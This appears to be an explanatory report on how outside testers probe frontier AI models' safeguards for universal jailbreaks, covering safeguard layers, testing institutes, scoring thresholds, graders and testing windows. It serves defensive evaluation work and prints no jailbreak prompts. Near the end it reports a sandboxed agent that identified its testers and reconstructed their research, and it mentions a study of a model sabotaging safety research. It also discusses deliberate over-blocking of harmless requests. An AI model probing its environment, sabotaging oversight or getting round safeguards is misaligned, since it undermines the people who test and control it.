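# External Testing of Frontier AI Models for Universal Jailbreaks in Long Agentic Tasks

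## Universal jailbreaks, the safeguards they defeat, and who tests them

In external jailbreak testing, an AI developer lets people outside the company try to break the protections that keep its models from helping with serious crimes. The testing covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and focuses mainly on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Government institutes, private security firms and non-profit research groups do this work before a model's release and often after it. They look above all for universal jailbreaks.

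A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests in a domain without being redesigned for each, though testers differ on how many requests count as "many". OpenAI defines universal jailbreaks in nearly the same way in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of models it released in July 2026, and concedes there that some probably exist for any model.

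Suppose a public library runs a chatbot and instructs it never to give away the ending of a novel. One reader stumbles on a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of a particular detective story but fails on every other book. The library can tolerate a jailbreak that narrow. Another reader finds a universal jailbreak, a wording that accepts any title in the catalogue and works for nearly all of them. The library's rule now protects very little, because the reader can pass the wording on to people who need no skill to use it.

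### Why testers care more about a method than an answer

A single forbidden answer is rarely enough to build a weapon or break into a bank. In its planning for biological misuse, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder the attacker even if the model gave one dangerous response. For cyberattacks, OpenAI says it worries comparatively little about jailbreaks specific to one task, because the useful help is agentic, meaning that the model carries out the task over many turns, using tools and acting on their results. A turn is one output or tool call together with the response to it, and OpenAI says these tasks take dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn, the model performs worse and the resources the attacker needs grow exponentially.

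OpenAI's argument, including the word "exponentially", holds to the extent that a block sets the attacker back by more than one turn, for instance by ending the session or getting the account closed. Suppose that an attacker must think up a new trick at every turn and that each trick works 95% of the time (an invented rate). If a single block ends the whole attempt, the chance of getting through 100 turns is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the attacker needs roughly 170 attempts on average for one success. If the attacker can instead retry the turn that failed, 100 turns take only about 105 tries. A universal jailbreak that keeps working removes most of the difficulty, since the attacker finds the trick once and uses it at every turn.

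The same preference appears in a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives a jailbreak zero for scope if it works for only one action or target, and three, the maximum, if it carries over without redesign to at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum gives even more weight to uplift, meaning what a model enables an attacker to do beyond what other available tools allow. A jailbreak that works on every request would therefore rate low if it yielded only what black-market services already sell.

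### One request and the layers it meets

Safeguards are all the layers that block misuse. This section uses those around GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, as an example because OpenAI describes them in some detail. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Sol to work as an agent, find a weakness in a company's live servers and break in, which OpenAI's policy prohibits.

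The first safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse such requests. The model can use the whole conversation, including whatever reasons the user has claimed, and can refuse before writing any dangerous text. But on biology prompts that OpenAI classes as severe, Sol on its own gave an acceptable response only 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. OpenAI says it does its biology safety training separately from the training of its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that a trick that works on the model should be no more likely than any other to work on the next layer.

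The next layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests, outputs or a model's internal activity and flag or block dangerous content. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on the messages in every conversation to sort them by topic. It would label both the break-in request and a student's question about network security as cybersecurity, and pass both on for closer inspection. Sol and the mid-priced Terra also have an activation classifier, which reads the numerical activity inside the model while the answer is forming. When that activity resembles the activity that precedes harmful content, the system holds back the text on its way to the user while a separate check examines it. Then either generation stops for good or the text resumes. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, has no activation classifier.

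A slower reasoning monitor handles what the classifiers pass on. OpenAI trained this language model to compare each response with a written taxonomy of threats, identify its category, if any, and block it if that category is high-risk. Unlike the topical classifier, it can tell the student from the intruder. In OpenAI's tests, the classifiers and monitor together had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, meaning they flagged that share of the dangerous examples. The examples were hard and many were borderline, so these figures probably understate the system's performance on everyday traffic. But skilled attackers produce hard examples on purpose, and the system missed almost one in five of the dangerous cybersecurity examples.

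If our intruder is patient and spreads the work over many conversations, the relevant safeguard is account enforcement. It looks for patterns in an account's behaviour that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI may respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, restricted access to cyber or biology capabilities, or a ban, and some cases go to a human reviewer. Enforcement cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can make it harder to keep trying, and the arithmetic above depended on how hard that is.

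The person asking may be a security engineer working on the company's own systems. OpenAI's trusted access programme lets such people and their organisations verify their identity and then get help with sensitive defensive work that the ordinary configuration would block. A parallel programme covers biology. Both programmes keep monitoring on and still prohibit the highest-risk categories of assistance. The result of testing GPT-5.6's safeguards therefore depends on which model in the family is tested and which class of user the tester imitates.

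A universal jailbreak of the deployed product must get past the model, the classifiers and the monitor with a single method, and an attacker who wants to keep using it must also avoid losing the account. Many published jailbreak scores cover much less. OpenAI's evaluation of multi-turn jailbreaks, for example, runs on the model without the full set of production safeguards, and the company says it measures one layer of the stack. A bad score there is a reason for concern about that layer, but it doesn't show whether the attack would get past the others.

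### Capability tests, safeguard tests and bug bounties

News reports often run together three activities that answer different questions.

Capability testing measures what a model can do, usually with the classifiers and other safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability being measured. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), from early December, reports a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. AISI called the result a floor on the models' abilities. The result doesn't show how hard it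 would be for a member of the public to get the same work out of the released product.

In safeguard testing, the model's protections are on and the tester acts as a determined misuser. AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a capability test, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, which shows why the safeguards matter. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of safeguard testing up to launch, often within hours, and that some of them kept working through long agentic tasks. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities on public hacking benchmarks intact. However, AISI's expert testers knew more about the defences than an ordinary user would, and OpenAI was repairing the system between rounds.

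A bug bounty is an open offer of money for a finding. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. Anyone could apply, but the company chose whom to admit. Bounties bring in people who do not work for a testing institute, and a successful entry proves a weakness as well as any other test result does. An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, because the developer seldom knows how many capable people tried or for how long, whereas the hours spent on a commissioned test can at least be counted.

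### The testers

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the science and technology ministry and calls itself the first state-backed organisation of its kind. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet, its task includes independently testing leading systems before and after deployment to find weaknesses in their safeguards, and working with the developers to repair them.

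Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Most writing on its tests uses the name CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and adds that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a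 White House office. Critics fear that findings could now be softened or withheld, while others expect the centre to gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The centre did still issue voluntary guidance in October, with two security agencies, on incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance draws on the centre's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards.

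Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. Many of these institutes cooperate in a network that has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since late 2025. The network works on shared measurement methods and has no authority over developers.

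Private firms do much of the testing too. Four private red-teaming organisations, which attack a system at its owner's invitation to find its faults, worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, with universal jailbreaks as their main target. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. It also values that such firms return for successive releases and already know its policies and past weak points. This familiarity comes with some loss of independence, since the developer picks the firms and wrote the public account of their work on GPT-5.6 in the system card.

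Non-profits can compare companies, which a developer's contractors are badly placed to do. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood its attacks.

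Sol's safeguards withstood the effort FAR.AI put into breaking them in July, but AISI broke them in every round of testing before launch. These results are compatible because the tests differed. AISI had inside information about the safeguards and could adapt to each repair. FAR.AI was estimating an outside attacker's costs, and it published three weeks after launch, by which time OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further red-teaming to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already found, and its evidence seems the better guide on this point because it comes from several rounds with the same outcome.

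Government testing of this kind is about two years old. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both were mainly capability tests, though the Sonnet exercise included some work on safeguards. Safeguards became a regular subject of testing during 2025. AISI's director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. By the summer of 2026, AISI was testing GPT-5.6 in repeated rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI changed it. In September reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold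 new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

### What the governments can and cannot demand

That episode exposed AISI's weak legal position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. It gets access through voluntary agreements with them. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warns in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of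 any outcome".

The British government has since announced an additional £120 million for AISI, on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to work with AISI on new standards and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. None of this obliges a developer to hand over a model. Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in his October plans.

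Cooperation is also voluntary in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. The White House completed the framework for it in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the framework's subject as the models' hacking capabilities, which makes it capability testing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it also covers safeguards, because the White House did not publish it on completion, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the president, promising internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, classes the accord as voluntary in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*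 (2026) and quotes the president's term for it, "self-policing". According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code if necessary. It can call on a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission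 to test a model before release, so a developer may lawfully put a model on the European market before any government has tried to jailbreak it.

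## Deciding in advance what counts as a universal jailbreak

Before a test begins, the tester and the developer have to turn three words in the definition of a universal jailbreak, "works", "many" and "prohibited", into rules. They choose a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, and list the behaviours in it that the model must not assist. They need a query set, which is a fixed list of prohibited requests for scoring every candidate jailbreak, and a rubric for deciding whether a response is a violative output, meaning one that the developer's policy prohibits. Finally, they decide how many times to try each query and what share of the queries must succeed for a jailbreak to count as universal.

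If any part of the definition is left open until the results are in, either side can change it to suit itself. A tester can drop the queries on which the method failed, and a developer can decide that the responses were never very dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. In AISI's example of the first step, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they are making. A requirement in this form is still too vague to score a jailbreak against until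 a query set, a rubric and a threshold make it specific.

The choice of domain alone can change the result, because developers put their strongest defences where they expect the worst harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that robustness varies a lot between domains even within one model, and that in one case a narrow category of biological misuse requests took about five hours to jailbreak. Testers can therefore learn little about a model's biology safeguards from a finding about fraud or hate speech.

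### Competing definitions

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked its private red-teaming firms for attacks that produced violative output on "multiple examples", which it graded with separate rubrics for biology and cybersecurity. It did not publish the number of examples required, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was two or twenty. OpenAI used this criterion only as a first pass, then tried the attacks on longer, agentic evaluations such as CyberGym and ExploitBench. A loose criterion does little harm at the first stage if a stricter one follows, but the word "universal" then covers findings of very different importance.

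FAR.AI's threshold is much more exact. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on three quarters of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. To save money, they first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half went on to another 24, and only those that again succeeded on half went on to the full 72. The paper gives the final threshold as "greater than" 75% in one place and "at least" 75% in another. A jailbreak that succeeds on exactly 54 of the 72 requests (75%) is universal only under the second wording.

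A jailbreak could reach the threshold of 54 out of 72 requests while failing every technical request in three of the six subdomains, if it succeeded on everything else. Half of the requests are technical, and they are spread evenly over the subdomains, so those failures would total only 18. The definition also does not cover agentic tasks, because FAR.AI sent its requests as chat messages, some with scripted follow-ups, and gave the models no multi-step task to carry out.

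Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks includes "breadth", the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero. Breadth is a matter of degree, and it depends less on the makeup of a query set than a pass/fail threshold does. For example, if a cybersecurity query set consists mostly of malware requests, a technique that works only on malware could pass a 75% threshold, but its breadth would be modest.

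OpenAI's account of the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 gives neither a threshold nor the source of the requests. It does record that AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, which would have let the testers check whether the policy prohibited a given output. But readers cannot tell whether AISI's jailbreaks would have met FAR.AI's threshold, or whether AISI would have accepted the ones FAR.AI counted in other models as universal.

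*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. It recommends shared benchmarks with results for each category of biological risk. It also recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. Any jailbreak result should be reported with that figure, because a model that refused every prompt would never fail a jailbreak test.

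### Eight out of ten, or five

In the earlier example, a library's chatbot must not give away the endings of novels. Suppose a tester tries one wording five times on each of ten novels. The chatbot reveals five of the endings every time, three in two of the five attempts, and two never. The wording has worked at least once on eight novels, but every time on only five. Whether it counts as universal depends on two rules that the library should have set before the test.

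| When a novel counts as broken | Novels broken | If half must break | If three quarters must break |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 8 of 10 | Universal | Universal |
| At least four successes in five attempts | 5 of 10 | Universal | Not universal |

The fifty responses are the same in both rows.

The number of repeats matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the wording has a 40% chance of getting each of the three doubtful endings on any attempt, and one success is enough to count a novel as broken. Suppose also that three quarters of the ten novels must break, which means eight. If the tester tries each novel once, the wording reaches eight only if it gets all three doubtful endings, and the chance of that is 0.4³, or about 6%. With the same chatbot and wording, the chance rises to about 78% with five attempts per novel and about 98% with ten.

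The lenient rule fits an attacker who can retry freely. The strict rule is better if the attacker loses the account after a few blocks or needs a long run of turns to go right. Testers can report both scores from the same responses. They should at least report the number of attempts, because "it worked on eight out of ten" means little without it.

### Drawing the line in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, it is often unclear whether a request belongs on the list of prohibited requests, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic trains the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use.

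- **Prohibited use** gives attackers far more than it gives defenders. Examples are ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic intends to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** could do great harm but is also the daily work of security professionals. It includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a company pays somebody to try to break into its systems. Anthropic expects to block these requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be acting in good faith.
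- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence, for example scanning publicly accessible systems or finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them.
- **Benign use** covers ordinary work such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Any block here is probably a false positive.

A legitimate penetration test differs from a break-in in who does the work and who authorised it. The two requests may be worded identically, and a classifier cannot verify who is asking or whether they have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these deliberately blocked requests the "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid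 a block.

Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets Fable 5 to answer ten requests it had previously blocked, all of them about scanning public systems. The tester has gained nothing that Anthropic especially wanted to keep from attackers, whereas the same score on requests for working ransomware would be a serious finding. Success on the scanning requests is also weak evidence that the wording would work on prohibited ones, because the scanning requests lie close to the classifier's boundary and may take little to get past it. A query set should therefore consist of requests that the policy prohibits, and a model's refusal does not establish that a request is prohibited. Testers who want to include the high-risk dual-use category can score it separately.

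The categories also shift over time. Anthropic treats the search for a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. A query can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

Developers also differ in what they prohibit. OpenAI lets ordinary users of GPT-5.6 look for vulnerabilities in code as long as a human leads the work, but its prohibited uses include long autonomous vulnerability research and chained attacks on other people's live systems. FAR.AI's cyber requests include privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than one should have), which Anthropic classes as high-risk dual use, and malware, which it classes as prohibited. Timm and colleagues tried to exclude technical requests with a plausible innocent purpose, so their requests are probably more harmful than those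 labels suggest. Still, a single score over the whole list combines two of Anthropic's categories, and a company that wanted to know which of its own rules had failed would need a separate score for each.

### Success on separate requests

Many published robustness figures are success rates, the share of harmful requests or attempts that drew a harmful answer. A success rate can be mistaken for a measure of universality. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to copyright. An attacker model without safety training ran the attacks automatically. In the June version of the study, which Franco later revised, three other models judged every apparent success, and two had to agree before it counted. The most successful type of attack drew a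 confirmed harmful answer on 11.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5.

That attack rewrites its prompt for each request in response to the model's replies. The 477 successes against Fable 5 may therefore have come from 477 different wordings, each of which works for only one request. Even a 100% success rate would leave that possibility open. The low rate doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak either, because the study didn't test whether a wording that worked on one request also worked on the others. A test for universality has to apply the same method to different requests.

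One part of the study comes closer to doing that. Franco applied six fixed types of disguise to the whole list, which made 46,956 attempts on each model. Only 85 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 21 against Fable 5. Even if a single disguise had produced all 85, it would have worked on about 1% of the list. This is fair evidence that none of the six is a universal jailbreak for these models, but the test didn't cover other methods.

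A success rate also depends on how often a model answers. In the revised study, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the attempts in the two types of attack that Franco compared across models, and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among answered attempts, the most successful type of attack worked at nearly the same rate against the two models, 10.1% and 9.7%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against that attack comes largely from declining to engage. An attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so the success rate over all attempts remains the better guide to what a user could extract. The rate among answered attempts is more useful to a developer who plans to make the model refuse less.

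### When the grader is wrong

A large test produces more responses than people can read, so AI models usually grade them, and the verdict depends partly on how strict those models are. In the revision, Franco replaced his three judges with five and required four to agree. One of the original three had confirmed 99–100% of the attempts it judged, which in effect let it decide the vote. The new judges still differed widely, confirming between 20.0% and 66.5% of the attempts that an earlier automatic check had flagged.

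The revision also added a newer model, Fable 5.1. If two votes out of five are enough, Opus 4.8 is the easiest of the three models to break, at 9.91% against 9.75% for Fable 5.1. If four votes are required, Fable 5.1 is the easiest, at 8.19% against 5.76% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule.

Timm and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human labels. The grader scores each response on how fully it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's request, and how much of the harmful content listed in the rubric it contains. A response counts as a jailbreak only if all three scores pass. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses, and after a second look at the disagreements, the grader matched the human verdict on 89.0% of the responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

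Errors of that size can keep a strong jailbreak below the 75% threshold. If they fell evenly across all responses, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of a domain's requests would score about 69% on average (0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023) and would not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of the requests to score 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a method that never failed would average only about 67%. The errors cannot be that even, since FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in an older model, Grok 4.3. Strong jailbreaks presumably produce plainer answers, which are easier to grade. But FAR.AI's method is still more likely to miss a universal jailbreak than to count one wrongly, and Timm and colleagues accept that their tests may have turned up more jailbreaks than they counted.

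A rubric has to make graders read the whole response, because the opening can be misleading. In a small manual check, Franco found that roughly a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A grader that read only the first lines would have marked them as safe. Other responses open with "Sure" but contain nothing harmful, and FAR.AI told its human labellers not to count these.

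### Who should write the queries

A developer knows its policy and the threats it fears most, and it can supply requests that are too sensitive to publish. But it also wants a good result, so even in good faith it may choose requests that resemble those it used to train its classifiers. The test then measures how well the classifiers handle requests like their training data. A tester who writes the requests avoids this problem but may include some that the policy allows, and the two sides will then argue about the policy instead of the jailbreak.

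Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that companies evaluate reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to play them down. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release, so he has his own interest in stronger outside judgement. But companies do have the incentive he describes, and it applies to the choice of queries as much as to the grading.

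The AI Security Institute has the developer state the requirement and third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. For query sets, this suggests that the developer should define which requests it prohibits, and the tester should choose a representative set of them. The tester should also withhold some of that set from the developer, so that the developer cannot simply patch its safeguards against those specific requests.

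The list is hard to write even for an independent tester, as FAR.AI found. Timm and colleagues had a language model draft the technical requests, and two experts then rated each one on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether it could be framed innocently without changing its substance. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, because legitimate industry uses many of the same materials and procedures. FAR.AI therefore also sent the requests without any jailbreak, and the models refused almost all of those in these two domains. Every tester needs this check, because a request that the model answers without a jailbreak cannot show that a jailbreak works. A refusal is weaker evidence that the request is dangerous, because a model with a wide safety margin also refuses many harmless requests.

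## Agreeing the testing window: access, time and a secure environment

Once the developer and the tester have defined success, they have to agree what the tester will attack and for how long. The testing window is the period in which an outside tester has access to a given version of the model and its safeguards. In Britain and the United States, the two sides negotiate its terms voluntarily. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate".

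### What the two sides have to settle

The agreement should specify the model, its exact version, the class of user the tester will imitate, and the safeguards that will be running. The name "GPT-5.6" is not precise enough, because the safeguards vary with the model and the class of user. They differ even between Sol and Terra, because OpenAI tunes the two models' activation classifiers separately, so a jailbreak that works on one may fail on the other. The agreement should also specify whether the developer may ban the tester's accounts. If bans are not allowed, the tester can keep trying when a real attacker often couldn't, and the test does not cover account enforcement.

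The tester and developer also need to agree on how much the tester may see and change. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), Britain's AISI asked for the model as the public would receive it and for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. It also wanted to switch the other safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the tester's choosing), and to talk regularly with the developer's technical staff before and during the test. Jailbreak testers can use the helpful-only version as a comparison. If a jailbreak fails on a task that this version cannot do either, the safeguards may have had nothing to do with the failure.

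Testers also need enough compute. AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If the limit is low, a tester may record an attack as failed when a criminal with more money would have continued and succeeded.

Logging is harder to agree on. In 2024 AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, because a developer that reads the logs learns the tester's methods and questions, including any the tester has withheld. But a developer can hardly run account enforcement without records. The two sides could agree to no logging while the tester uses the withheld questions, and normal logging during a separate test of enforcement.

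A working jailbreak is dangerous in itself, so the agreement has to specify who may learn of it and when. OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards summarises an internal report and omits details that attackers could use. Outsiders have to trust that the summary is fair, but they would need less trust if testers had the right to disclose which version they tested, what access they had, how many hours they spent and what the result was, while keeping the method secret. The developer needs time to make repairs before publication, but an open-ended veto would allow it to suppress a bad result.

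AISI also limits which of its own staff know about sensitive findings. In 2024 it said that it divided staff into groups that saw only what they needed, and used code names for each company and each pre-release test. It was still working out then how to tell a developer about a finding that might be relevant to national security.

### The timetable for GPT-5.6

The four private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 36 days before its release on 9 July. During that time, OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards in response to their findings. AISI tested in "several rounds", but OpenAI has not published the number of rounds or their dates.

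| | Private organisations | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of access | 3 June 2026 | Not published |
| Pattern of work | More than a month, with repairs along the way | Several rounds, with repairs in response to findings |
| Reasoning of the safety monitor | Yes | Yes |
| Live classifier labels | Yes | Yes |
| Exact policy wording | Not listed | Yes |
| After release | Outside assessment continues, by testers OpenAI does not name | OpenAI has committed to further testing |

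The private organisations accessed the model through a custom connection that, according to OpenAI, mirrors the product's behaviour. In its account of their work, OpenAI does not say how they divided their time among Sol, Terra and Luna.

A 36-day window is reasonable by the standards AISI described in 2024, but it leaves little slack. At the time, AISI sorted its tests into three tiers. Light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests, which added manual work and new attack strategies, took one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks. The window has room for one test of the most thorough kind, but if testers find a jailbreak near the end, only days remain to fix it and retest.

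Testing on long agentic tasks takes more time than testing in chat. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times for successful runs on the hardest of AISI's simulated networks of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can start many runs at once, but if each attempt builds on the result of the last, they have to wait for each run to finish. At 42.6 hours a run, 36 days is enough for about 20 consecutive attempts, and a week for fewer than four. Many agentic tests are much shorter, but a tester who wants to see whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a task of that length should ask for weeks.

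### What testers can see and attackers cannot

The testers of GPT-5.6 had grey-box access, meaning access to some internal information that an ordinary user would not have. Someone attacking the released product sees an answer, a refusal, or an answer that breaks off. AISI's testers could also see:

- the exact wording of the policy, which told them where OpenAI drew its lines
- the reasoning of the safety monitor, which told them why it had allowed or blocked a response
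- the classifiers' decisions as they happened, which told them whether a classifier had flagged an attempt

A combination lock shows why such information saves time. Opening a lock with three wheels of ten digits each can take up to 1,000 tries if you learn only whether it has opened. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, it takes at most 30, ten for each wheel. Adding a fourth wheel raises the maximum to 10,000 tries without clicks, but only to 40 with them.

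Layers of safeguards are less regular than the wheels of a combination lock, and they are not independent, but the lock still shows why a tester's hours can't be converted into an outsider's at a fixed rate. The rate depends on the number of layers and how much an ordinary user can learn about each one from the product's behaviour. A criminal with an ordinary account would probably need longer than the few hours AISI often took with GPT-5.6, but nobody can calculate how much longer from AISI's hours alone.

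Outsiders also have advantages that testers lack. They have no deadline, there are many of them, and they can share what they learn. Some of the developer's confidential information may also leak, so the developer would be unwise to treat attackers' ignorance of its policy wording as a lasting defence.

For a developer with five weeks until launch, testing with grey-box access is still the best use of most of that time. OpenAI argues that this access let testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than they could have with ordinary product access. A weakness is also just as real when the tester had help finding it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that once a system has completed a task in a test, evaluators know for certain that it has at least that capability.

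Estimating how long an attacker would need requires a second team with ordinary accounts and no inside information. If both teams start on the same day with the same version, and both succeed, the ratio of their hours gives a rough estimate of how an attacker's time would compare with the first team's on that system. With only two teams the estimate would be very rough, because one might be more skilled, but it would still be better evidence than a guess. The developer could improve it by swapping the teams' roles at the next release.

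Differences in access also make it harder to compare releases. OpenAI calls the access it gave to GPT-5.6's safeguards "unprecedented". If testers found more jailbreaks in this release than in earlier ones, the extra access could explain part of the increase. A similar problem arose in AISI's separate study of whether Sol would sabotage safety research. AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, and OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that depend on the reasoning.

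A tester has more to protect when a developer shares more with it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has published a matrix of access and risk for outside evaluators, along with security controls. In April 2026 AISI reported on a test of some of its own protections, in which it placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A tester that holds a developer's policy wording and unreleased models has to assume that the agents it tests may learn more than it intended.

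### One window, several rounds or no end date

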